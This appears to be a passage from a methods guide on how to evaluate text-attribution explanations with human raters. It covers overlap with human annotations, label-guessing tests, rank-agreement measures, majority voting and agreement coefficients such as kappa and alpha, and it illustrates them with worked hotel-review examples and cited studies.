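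Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting some. For these methods, the same benchmark ranks the words by score, moves a cut-off down the ranking, and summarises precision and recall over all the cut-offs in one number between 0 and 1. Attention weights got 0.61 on a set of short common-sense questions, where random scores got 0.59, and 0.42 on movie reviews, where random scores got 0.26. Both did better on the questions because people had marked a large share of the words in them, so almost any ranking did well.

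Despite these problems, overlap with human annotations is still a main test of highlighted evidence. *Jevidence* (2026) evaluates a new attribution method mostly by this overlap, including whether the top-ranked part of the text contains any human-marked evidence. That measure ignores span length, so it avoids the problem with "rude" and "the staff were rude", but it gives the same credit for including one word of the evidence as for including all of it. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) trains one model to highlight text for another and reports a token F1 of up to 0.78 against human-marked supporting facts. The highlighter was not trained on those marks, so unlike the model in *WT5?!*, it can't have learned the annotators' habits from them.

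### Guessing the label from the evidence alone

The last task hides the rest of the review:

> Here is part of a hotel review: "... staff were rude ...". Is the review positive or negative? Positive / Negative / Can't tell

If raters can correctly guess the classifier's label from the evidence, the evidence is enough to convey it. The experimenter can score these guesses, rather than relying on raters' opinions of the evidence. The task is a simple kind of forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from its explanation. More demanding versions first train people on examples of the model's behaviour.

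Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's guessing test used product reviews and scientific abstracts that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. A correct guess of the classifier's label scored 1 point if the rater was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong guesses scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. Three crowd workers judged each product review, so two confident correct guesses and one unconfident wrong guess would average (1 + 1 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.5.

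LIME also did best on the abstracts, averaging 0.70, compared with 0.07 for random words. Random phrases scored 0.29, higher than two established attribution methods when those methods marked single words, because a phrase tells the reader more than a word does, regardless of how it was chosen.

Lu and colleagues (2024) varied how many words people saw from 100 movie reviews and 100 news items. They showed the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that each of seven attribution methods ranked highest, or the same number of random words. Dots replaced the hidden words so that people could see how far apart the visible ones were. Five of the 800 workers answered each task, and the study used the most common answer.

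Integrated gradients did best on both datasets. Workers shown the ten words it selected from each movie review identified the label for 81 of the 100 reviews, compared with 42 for random words. With 40 words, they identified 87 and 54.

Showing workers more words sometimes turned a right guess into a wrong one, which the researchers call a flip. In one negative review, workers guessed correctly from 5 or 10 of the words chosen by integrated gradients, but wrongly from 20, 30 or 40. The researchers think added words such as "well" misled them. Depending on the method, 18 to 54 of the 100 movie reviews flipped at least once. A result for one highlight length may not hold for another, so an experimenter should test several.

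Removing the context can also mislead readers. From "rude" alone, nearly everyone would guess "negative", even if the full sentence is "the staff were never rude". If the classifier ignored "never" and answered "negative", the explanation deserves credit because readers guessed the classifier's label. But if the classifier handled "never" correctly and answered "positive", the same highlight leads readers to the wrong label.

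Raters should not see the model's label before they guess. In another task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people for the true label of texts that the classifier was unsure about, and showed them its predicted label and probabilities along with fragments for and against that label. When the fragments were randomly chosen words from product reviews, people's scores averaged 0.53 when the classifier was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. With LIME's words, they averaged 0.50 and −0.45. Since the choice of words made so little difference, people were probably following the displayed prediction.

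Even when the label is hidden, the task has a serious flaw. An explanation can lead readers to a label because someone selected the evidence to argue for it. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built systems that select evidence this way. Each system received a passage, a multiple-choice question and one of the possible answers, right or wrong, and searched for the sentence that would most raise a question-answering model's confidence in that answer.

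People then saw the question, the possible answers and that one sentence, without the rest of the passage. The experiment used 100 questions from English exams with four options each, and five people responded for every pairing of a question with an assigned answer. The table shows how often they chose the assigned answer:

| Sentence shown | All assigned answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
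|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Chosen by a person to support the answer | 41.6% | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Chosen by the best system | 42.0% | 74.6% | 31.1% |

Showing people one sentence from the passage nearly doubled the rate at which they chose a wrong answer, from 15.8 to 31.1 percent. The system was about as good as a person at raising this rate. Right answers were easier to argue for, but people chose them 52.5 percent of the time with no evidence. A guessing test therefore also needs a condition in which raters see no highlight.

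A question-answering model gives only one of the four answers, but Perez and colleagues found evidence for all four. So for every question, at least three of the chosen sentences supported an answer the model had not given. Those sentences can't be the reasons for its output, but many of them would pass as good explanations in a guessing test.

The hotel review has the same weakness. A program that marks "the staff were rude" whenever the label is "negative" and "spotless rooms" whenever it is "positive" would score almost perfectly, even for the classifier that relies on "Tuesday". An experimenter can check for this by running the attribution method again on the label the classifier rejected. If readers guess "positive" from "spotless rooms" as readily as they guess "negative" from "the staff were rude", the method is good at finding support for whatever label it is given, and the readers'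 guesses are not evidence of why the classifier chose "negative".

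## Asking raters to rank the evidence

Suppose a hotel review makes five complaints:

- A: The staff were rude.
- B: The lobby smelled of smoke.
- C: Our room was dirty.
- D: Breakfast was cold.
- E: The walls were thin.

If raters answer yes or no for each sentence, they will probably accept all five as support for the label "negative". An attribution method that gives most weight to the thin walls would then do as well as one that gives most weight to the rude staff. A ranking can separate them, because it shows whether the method's top sentence is also people's top sentence. The question could read:

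> The label for this review is "negative". Put these sentences in order, from the one that supports the label most to the one that supports it least. Two sentences may share a place.

The list should include sentences that the method scored low, so that raters can point out strong evidence it missed.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

Say the attribution method orders the sentences A, B, C, D, E, and people order them A, C, B, E, D. Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair. Five sentences make 10 pairs. The orders agree on 8 of them and disagree on 2 (B against C, and D against E), so

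tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 on average when they are random. A tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80 percent of pairs.

Spearman's rho has the same range but uses the distance d between an item's places in the two orders. Here A stays where it is and the other four sentences each move by one place, so the squared distances add up to 4. With n items and no ties,

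rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The same two orders therefore score 0.6 on one measure and 0.8 on the other, which matters when comparing results across studies.

Neither measure gives special weight to the top of the list. If people had ordered the sentences B, A, C, E, D, tau and rho would still be 0.6 and 0.8, even though people would now rank the method's top sentence second. It's worth reporting separately how often the top sentences match. With five sentences, a random choice would match people's top sentence 20 percent of the time.

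Two rankings of a short list can also agree by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five sentences, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6 with the method's order. A single review is therefore weak evidence, so the experimenter should average tau over many reviews and compare it with the average for random scores.

Average precision suits cases where people mark some items as relevant without ordering them. Suppose another group of raters marks only A, C and D. The experimenter goes down the method's order and, at each relevant sentence, notes what share of the sentences so far are relevant. This is 1 of 1 at A, 2 of 3 at C and 3 of 4 at D, so

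average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.81.

Random orders of these sentences would average 0.73 because most of the sentences are relevant, so that score is less impressive than it sounds. Mean average precision, the mean over many cases, needs a random baseline for the same reason.

If raters grade the items, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) accounts for the difference between a strong item and a weak one, which average precision ignores. Suppose raters give A 3 points, C 2, D 1 and the others 0. NDCG divides each item's points by log₂(place + 1), so items lower in the order count for less. The method's order scores 3/1 + 2/2 + 1/2.32, or 4.43. The best possible order, A, C, D, scores 4.76, so the NDCG is 4.43 / 4.76, or 0.93. Random orders would average 0.74.

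### Ties, long tails and signs

Raters may find two sentences equally strong, and forcing them to choose adds noise. Suppose people put A first, B and C joint second, then E and D. The orders now agree on 8 pairs and disagree on 1, and the tied pair, B and C, counts as neither. The formula above gives 7/10, or 0.7. A version called tau-b divides by √(10 × 9), where 10 and 9 are the numbers of untied pairs in the two orders, and gives 0.74. For Spearman's rho, tied items each get the average of their places, so B and C are both ranked 2.5.

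The method's own scores can tie too, often at zero. If the software lists tied words in text order, earlier words rank higher, which brings back the position bias that the comparison highlights were meant to control. Tied words should share a rank here as well.

Ranking every word in a long text creates a bigger problem. Imagine a 100-word review in which only five words matter, and the method and people agree perfectly on those five and their order. The other 95 words have no meaningful order, so the two rankings agree on how to order any two of them only by chance. Such pairs make up 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs of words in the review. The expected tau is therefore 485/4,950, or about 0.10, which looks like almost no agreement.

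*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) used tau over all words to compare attribution methods with one another. For a small language model, the average tau between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29 across five datasets. Even between integrated gradients and a Shapley method built on it, tau was only 0.39 to 0.55. These figures can't show whether the methods disagreed about the important words or only about the order of the rest.

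Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their rank correlation with other methods, mainly because no attribution method has been established as a standard. They suggested checking explanations against human intuition instead, but that tests plausibility and requires suitable human data. They had to leave out one existing set of human annotations because it didn't cover every word and so couldn't supply a full ranking.

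For long lists, top-k agreement is usually more informative. It is the share of the method's k highest-ranked items that are also among people's k highest. In the 100-word example, top-5 agreement is 100 percent, and chance would give 5 percent. In the five-sentence review, top-3 agreement is also 100 percent, but chance would give 60 percent. The experimenter should choose k before seeing the results, since a different k can favour a different method.

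Some attribution methods also give negative scores to words that count against the label. In a review labelled "negative", "spotless" might have a large negative score. Sorting by score puts it last, but sorting by absolute value puts it near the top. Raters who order words by support for the label will put it last, so the experimenter should keep the sign when sorting.

Some ways of calculating the scores discard the sign before the words are ranked. A gradient method produces many numbers for each word, one for each dimension of the model's internal representation, and the experimenter has to combine them. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared scores for English sentences with scores for the matching words in their translations. For one gradient method, Spearman's rho averaged 0.06 when they took the mean of the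 numbers and 0.72 when they combined the squares, which removes the sign. This shows that one method can produce very different rankings, but because the study tested consistency, it doesn't show which version people would find more sensible.

### Grading each item separately

Ranking a list takes effort because a rater has to compare each item with the others. It is often easier to have raters grade the items one at a time, then sort the items by average grade.

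In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) collected such grades for phrases from clothing reviews and text messages. Their classifier looked for patterns, such as "nothing" followed by a positive word. The standard explanation scored each pattern separately, while their method let one pattern strengthen or weaken another, so that "better" could count for less after "nothing". Five crowd workers graded each phrase on a five-point scale, from definitely positive to definitely negative for the reviews and from definitely spam to definitely non-spam for the messages.

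The study used 500 texts from each dataset. For phrases from the reviews, the average grades correlated at 0.53 with the standard explanation's scores and at up to 0.69 with the new method's. For phrases from the messages, these figures were −0.02 and 0.13. These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves rather than their ranks, so a few extreme scores can have a large effect.

The poor result for spam probably has more to do with the question than with the explanations, because workers saw each phrase without the message around it. "Worthless" is clearly negative on its own, but "win" and "call" also appear in ordinary messages. Agreement among the workers, corrected for chance, was 0.36 for the review phrases and only 0.12 for the spam phrases. When raters barely agree, their average is a poor standard for judging a method. Showing workers the whole message would have been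 a better test.

The scale also mixes direction with strength. A method could do well by separating positive phrases from negative ones, even if it put the negative ones in the wrong order. To test the order, the experimenter would have to compute a rank correlation within each review, using only the phrases that support the label.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni kept only texts that the classifier labeled with a probability above 0.9, so that weak predictions and ambiguous texts would not make the explanations look bad. They also left out a third dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, because people can tell these apart only about 55 percent of the time. This was sensible, since raters need to be able to do a task to judge which evidence matters for it.

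### When people accept more than one explanation

Average precision depends on having a complete list of relevant items. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* that an incomplete list can make a model look much worse than it is. Models ranked about 9,000 facts by how well they helped explain the answer to a school science question, and each question had one stored explanation of about six facts. These facts explain why an answer is correct, not how a model reached it, but scoring highlighted evidence raises the same problem.

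One question is what will probably happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The stored explanation is that roots are part of a plant and that plant roots inhibit erosion. A model instead chose facts such as "Tree roots decrease soil erosion." Its explanation was good but scored zero because it shared no facts with the stored one.

To get a fuller list, the researchers had experienced science teachers grade about 29 facts per question from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core), with two teachers for each question. The teachers gave 126,000 ratings in total and found about 18 relevant facts per question that the stored explanation lacked, about 10 of them important or core. The total of 18 is somewhat generous because the researchers averaged the two grades and rounded up, so a fact counted as relevant even if one teacher gave it 1 and the other gave it 0.

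The new ratings changed the models' mean average precision and also their order:

| Model | Stored explanation only | Facts rated important or core | All facts rated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

TFR-BERT moved from last place to first when only important and core facts counted, then back to last when minor details also counted. This is partly because it was trained on the teachers' ratings, while the other two models were trained on the stored explanations. The teachers also graded a shortlist drawn mostly from the top choices of BERT and RoBERTa, so a relevant fact that only another model found would have no rating and would count as wrong.

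Even the teachers' ratings were incomplete. The researchers also checked whole explanations by hand for 50 questions. For one model that writes its explanations, 53 percent of the facts were relevant according to the automatic score, but 82 percent were relevant according to the manual check. The automatic score rated 10 percent of that model's explanations as complete, compared with 21 percent for a model that fills in templates. In the manual check, the figure was 44 percent for both models. Experimenters who compare attribution methods against a stored ranking should therefore have raters check any of each method's top items that are missing from the ranking.

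The teachers agreed on the exact grade 61 percent of the time, and most disagreements were by one point. Some preferred fuller explanations than others did. They also found it hard to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation, which is a drawback of grading facts one at a time.

### Picking the single most important sentence

An even cheaper design asks each rater to pick one sentence. The experimenter then ranks the sentences by their number of votes.

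Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026), in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, did this for 500 five-sentence stories. The study was about which events matter in a story, but its design carries over directly to explanations. Each story received five votes from crowd workers, who first had to match five stories with their summaries. In one story, Bob's serve hits Ricky in the head during a tennis game, and Ricky faints. The researchers considered the hit the most important event, but their best method, which compares each sentence with the whole story, ranked the fainting first and the hit second.

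The votes were often divided. On average, they were split as if each story had two equally good candidates. The researchers tested how stable the rankings were by collecting five more votes for each of 50 stories. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings was 0.50, so a second group of five people would often produce a noticeably different order.

Even this figure should be interpreted carefully, because five votes can't rank five sentences properly. If three people choose the hit and two choose the fainting, the other three sentences tie at zero. If the next group splits two to three, the top sentence changes, but rho between the groups is still 0.88 because both ignored the same three sentences. If all five people choose the same sentence, the other four tie. The design works well for identifying the top sentence, but to get a full order, the experimenter should ask raters to grade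 each sentence.

Simple baselines matter as much here as they do for yes-or-no questions. Ranking the sentences by position, with the last as the most important, gave a rho of 0.29 with the human order. The researchers' best method reached 0.44 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.53. GPT-4.1's score is slightly above the 0.50 between groups of people, but this doesn't mean that it judges stories better than people do, because the human figure includes noise from two groups of five raters and GPT-4.1's includes noise from only one.

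GPT-4.1 got the rho of 0.53 by voting ten times on each story, nearly always for the same sentence. When it scored every sentence instead, rho was almost unchanged at 0.52, but the model ranked sentences with at least one human vote above those with none in 79 percent of comparisons, up from 71 percent. Repeated votes from a language model therefore carry less information about the lower ranks than its direct scores do.

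### Reproducing a model's ranking

Some models output a ranking. For instance, a search engine orders passages by how well they match a query, and an attribution method scores the words that influenced this order. People can then try to reconstruct the order from the word scores, which is a form of forward simulation.

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, ran such a test with 30 participants. Each saw ten sets of five short passages, with a bar chart of word scores from a randomly chosen attribution method. Participants did not see the query. They put the passages in order of importance, and the researchers compared this order with the model's:

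| Word scores from | Mean tau |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 |
| EXS | 0.43 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 |

Random scores still gave 0.23, probably because people could guess from the passages themselves which ones mattered. The four real methods all did much better, so their word scores helped people reconstruct the order.

The lead of the researchers' own method, RankSHAP, is much less certain. Each method had about 60 orders if the sets were spread evenly. With only five passages, tau varies so much that each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. People who saw the same scores agreed with one another (0.65) more than they agreed with the model under any method.

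Participants also guessed the query, and a language model rated how close each guess was to the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. RankSHAP had a larger lead on this task, scoring 0.69 against 0.58 for the next best method. Guessing the query tests whether the scored words convey the topic, while reordering the passages tests whether those words convey how the model ranks passages.

### Ranking whole explanations

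Raters can also rank complete explanations of the same output. This shows which explanation they prefer, but not which piece of evidence in it they find strongest. An explanation can rank higher because it reads better, even if its main evidence is weaker.

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which Sun included in a 2026 thesis, 12 people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. The explanations described why a language model was unsure whether a claim was true. One came from a plain prompt. For another, the researchers gave the model pairs of phrases that agreed or conflicted, and for the remaining one they also steered the model's attention toward those phrases. Each participant ranked explanations for ten claims on five criteria, and could give nearly identical explanations the same place. The explanations had neutral names and appeared in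 random order. These are the mean places on three of the criteria, where 1 is best:

| Criterion | Plain prompt | With phrases | With phrases and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

The differences are small, particularly for overall quality. The paper reports a clear preference for the new approach, which ranked first for overall quality 68 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the plain prompt. The 68 percent appears to combine both new versions. If raters ranked the three explanations at random, one of the two new versions would come first 67 percent of the time, so this result shows almost no preference.

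The participants also agreed very little. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.002 to 0.494 across the criteria and groups of claims, and 16 of the 20 values were below 0.1. Steering improved an automatic measure of faithfulness, while people preferred the version without it by less than 0.02 places. The paper suggests that this shows a mild trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, but the preference is far too small to support that.

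### Ordering evidence for a reader

Someone checking a claim needs yet another order. If the two strongest sentences contain the same information, people will rank both near the top, but the reader learns little from the second. It's better to show a weaker sentence that adds missing information.

Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, build their measures around this reader. One of their examples is the claim that "Telos" is an album by a band formed in New York City. One sentence says that the album is by Forevermore, and another says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. Neither refutes the claim alone, but together they do. The minimal sufficient rank is the place in the list where the reader first has enough evidence to decide. If the two sentences are first and third, this rank is 3, while the best possible is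 2. The score is then

1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5.

A perfect order scores 1, and every unnecessary sentence lowers the score. Spearman's rho between the order and people's relevance ranking would not measure how well the order avoids repetition.

The researchers had language models order the sentences by choosing one at a time, taking into account the ones already chosen. With GPT-4o, this raised the mean score to 0.75, from 0.69 when the model ordered all the sentences at once. When a claim needed at least three sentences, the score was only 0.51.

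In a study with five participants and 100 claims, people who read the ranked evidence reached the right verdict 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people who saw a fixed selection of sentences. They also read fewer sentences, 2.48 on average instead of 3.85. However, people in the ranking condition could keep reading until they were satisfied, while the others had to decide from the fixed selection and were undecided 23 percent of the time. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from access to more evidence rather than from the ranking.

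## Combining raters' answers

Several people usually judge each piece of evidence, and they often disagree. If four of five raters say that "the staff were rude" supports the label "negative", the experimenter can record the item as relevant, record that 80 percent of its raters found it relevant, or both. The most common choice is a majority vote, where the experimenter records the answer that more than half of the item's raters gave.

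### When a majority vote helps

Majority votes reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose there is a correct answer to whether a span supports a label, and three raters each independently find it with probability 0.7. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 0.784. With five raters, the probability rises to 0.837.

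The arithmetic is just as reliable in the wrong direction. If the review says "the staff were never rude" and 60 percent of raters overlook "never", each rater is right with probability 0.4, and adding raters makes the result worse:

| Each rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

A real set of reviews probably contains both kinds of item. If raters are right 90 percent of the time on 60 percent of the items, and 40 percent of the time on the rest, the average rater is right 70 percent of the time. A majority of three is right on only 72 percent of items, and so is a majority of five. With a very large number of raters, the majority is right on only 60 percent, because it gets every misleading item wrong. Adding raters can't fix a mistake that most raters make, so it's worth reading some unanimous items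 as well as the split ones.

### What a majority hides

Majority voting treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a 5 to 0 vote, and this can change which attribution method wins. For example, two methods might each produce one highlight for each of 100 reviews, with five raters judging every highlight. Raters approve all of method A's highlights by 3 to 2. They approve 80 of method B's highlights by 5 to 0 and reject the other 20 by 3 to 2. By majority vote, A wins by 100 percent to 80 percent. But 60 percent of the individual votes favoured A's highlights, compared with 88 percent for B's.

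Taking the most common answer can also hide disagreement when answers are graded. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the plausibility of a model's highlights on 40 social-media posts, using a scale from 1 to 5. One post received the ratings 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, and another received 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The most common answer is 4 for both posts, although raters disagreed much more about the second.

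A majority is also easy to reach by chance. Three raters who answer yes or no always produce one, even if they answer at random. With three options, at least two of three random answers match 78 percent of the time, since only 6 of the 27 possible sets of answers are all different. If the random raters favour one option, choosing it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent, this rises to 86 percent. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* reports that three workers with three options reached a majority on over 90 percent of documents, which should be compared with a chance rate of at least 78 percent.

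Raters often disagreed in HateXplain, the collection of social-media posts that Muscato and colleagues used. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified a harmful label. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (Tsukamoto and Li, 2026) notes that the workers chose three different labels for 919 of the 20,148 posts. The other 95 percent have a majority label, but many of these majorities were not unanimous. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that workers disagreed on the label for 48.7 percent of posts in the training set. That set leaves out the three-way splits, so the vote on these posts was 2 to 1.

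Adding raters doesn't guarantee a majority when there are more than two options. Five random answers to a three-option question split 2–2–1 in 37 percent of cases. Dropping these items makes the raters look more consistent than they were. If three raters each choose a different option, a fourth rater has to match one of them, but the winning answer then has only two of the four votes.

### Agreement coefficients

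An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 100 spans:

| | Rater B: relevant | Rater B: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: relevant** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A: irrelevant** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 spans. But both call 90 percent of spans relevant, so if each handed out the same answers at random, they would still agree on most of them. Both would say "relevant" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of spans and "irrelevant" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, for a chance agreement of 82 percent. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

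kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, while Fleiss' kappa can handle more, as long as every item has the same number of answers.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

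alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.10. Of the 200 answers, 180 are "relevant" and 20 are "irrelevant", so two answers drawn at random from them would differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not mathematically equivalent for two raters with no missing answers, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater says "relevant", while alpha pools all the raters' answers. If rater A had said "relevant" in all ten splits, kappa would rise to 0.46 and alpha would stay at 0.45. The gap grows as raters differ more in strictness.

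Alpha is usually more convenient for relevance judgements because it works with any number of raters and with missing answers. It can also count small disagreements less than large ones. If the options are "relevant", "partly" and "irrelevant", the experimenter can number them 2, 1 and 0 and use squared differences, so that a disagreement between "relevant" and "irrelevant" counts four times as much as one between "relevant" and "partly".

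Both coefficients can be very low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, gives an extreme example. Two raters checking the data each approved 95.0 percent of the pairs they saw and agreed on 90.4 percent, but kappa was −0.011. The paper treats this as a known paradox of kappa and also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, at 0.894.

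But the low kappa here reflects a real lack of agreement about which pairs to reject. Each rater rejected 5 percent of the pairs, and the published figures imply that both rejected the same pair only about 0.2 percent of the time, which is roughly what chance would give. Knowing that one rater rejected a pair therefore barely helps predict whether the other did. The 95% interval for kappa, −0.050 to 0.029, is narrow enough that a small sample doesn't explain the low value. Most of the pairs may well be good, but the raters' rejections are a poor guide to which ones are bad.

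AC1 barely reflects whether raters reject the same spans. With two options, its chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of one answer. In the 100-span example that is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. This is almost the same as in *BanTMedQA*, although the raters in the example rejected five of the same spans. It is simpler to supplement kappa by reporting agreement on each answer separately. In the example, the raters gave 180 "relevant" answers, of which 170 (94 percent) matched the other rater's, and 20 "irrelevant" answers, of which 10 (50 percent) matched. In *BanTMedQA*, only about 4 percent of rejections matched.

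Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted, and an interval is more useful than an adjective. For the 100 spans, the 95% interval around 0.44 runs from below 0.2 to above 0.7. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends bootstrapping intervals for Fleiss' kappa. The program draws 100 spans at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each span's answers together. It recalculates kappa, repeats both steps a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. If several spans come from the same review, it should draw whole reviews instead of individual spans.

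It also helps to report agreement for each pair of raters. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people classified newspaper articles, and each pair had 40 articles in common. The pooled kappa was 0.74, but the kappas for the individual pairs were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. The interval for the lowest pair ran from 0.16 to 0.73. A reader who saw only the pooled kappa would not know that two of the raters may have applied the instructions differently.

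### Agreement with one another and with a system

Raters can agree with one another and still disagree with the explanation they are judging. If an attribution method highlights "Tuesday" and all five raters judge the word irrelevant, the raters agree perfectly but the method scores zero. "Agreement was 90 percent" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenters say which kind they measured.

An automatic judge's agreement with the majority should not be compared with the agreement between two individual raters, because the majority's answer is less noisy than one rater's. Suppose each rater is independently right on 70 percent of yes-or-no items and the judge is always right. Two raters then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of items, while the judge agrees with each rater on 70 percent and with a majority of five on 84 percent.

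Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, keep the comparisons separate. They study sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They built an AI agent that explains a feature by connecting the text that activates it to the words it makes more likely. One feature, for example, responds to words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". A language model scores each explanation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass.

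To check these scores, two researchers rated the plausibility of 40 explanations without seeing the scores or each other's answers. They also classified the relationship between each feature's input and output as equivalence, a shift from one meaning to another, or no coherent connection.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2, pass or fail | 37 of 40 | 0.826 |
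| Rater 1 and rater 2, type of relation | 28 of 40 | 0.576 |
| Automatic score and rater 1, pass or fail | 38 of 40 | not given |
| Automatic score and rater 2, pass or fail | 37 of 40 | not given |

This is a good model for a report because it shows that the automatic score matches each rater about as well as the raters match each other. Confidence intervals would have improved it, since 37 of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 80 to 97 percent. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so they may share ideas about what makes an explanation plausible that outsiders don't hold.

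The full table of answers would have helped too. For the type of relation, the published figures imply that the two raters would agree by chance about 29 percent of the time. Raters who used three labels in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used them in different proportions. They probably distinguished two of the labels differently, which clearer definitions might fix.

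### Combining marks on words

When raters highlight the text themselves, the experimenter has to combine sets of words rather than single answers. Say three raters mark "rude", "staff were rude" and "the staff were rude". The last column shows the token F1 of an explanation that marks only "rude":

| Rule | Words kept | Result | Token F1 of "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Those marked by every rater | "rude" | 1.00 |
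| Majority | Those marked by more than half | "staff were rude" | 0.50 |
| Union | Those marked by any rater | "the staff were rude" | 0.40 |
| Graded shares | All, weighted by votes | the 1/3, staff 2/3, were 2/3, rude 1 | needs a measure for weights |

Intersection keeps only the words that every rater marked, but it fails when a review contains plenty of evidence. If one rater marks the smoke, another the cold breakfast and another the rude staff, the intersection is empty. A majority vote also leaves nothing, even though all three marked real complaints. Union keeps every word that any rater marked, including mistakes, and grows with each added rater. Graded shares record the fraction of raters who marked each word, so they distinguish a word that one person marked from a word that everyone marked.

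With an even number of raters, the tie rule can matter more than the choice of majority vote. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least 50 percent of the raters who supplied marks chose it. With three raters, this is an ordinary majority. With two, it is a union because one rater's mark is enough to keep a word, whereas requiring more than 50 percent would give an intersection.

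Several studies have compared the rules by training classifiers on HateXplain. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that four models lost less confidence in the label when given only the union than when given only the intersection, and concludes that disputed words carry useful information. That's plausible, but the union is also longer, which alone may explain the result. Testing the intersection with random words added to match the union's length would have separated these explanations.

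Tsukamoto and Li trained a model to predict the label and the marked words together. They scored its highlights against all three raters' original marks, so only the training data differed between rules:

| Marks used in training | Label accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 68.5% | 0.53 |
| Majority | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| Union | 67.6% | 0.58 |
| Graded shares | 69.7% | 0.45 |

Graded shares gave the best accuracy and the worst highlights, and union did the reverse. The accuracy differences are small, though. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,924 test posts, which gives a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between runs.

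Muscato and colleagues added a second collection, HateBRXplain, with about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Two experts judged each comment. Krippendorff's alpha for the marked words was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for HateXplain. For the labels it was 0.75, compared with 0.42. HateXplain's crowd workers therefore agreed slightly more about the words than about the label, while the experts agreed more about the label. The collections differ in language, number of labels and type of rater, so it's hard to say which of these explains the gap.

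Raw agreement can be high even when alpha is 0.49. If raters mark about a fifth of the words, this alpha means that two raters make the same decision on about 84 percent of all words, mostly because both leave the same words unmarked.

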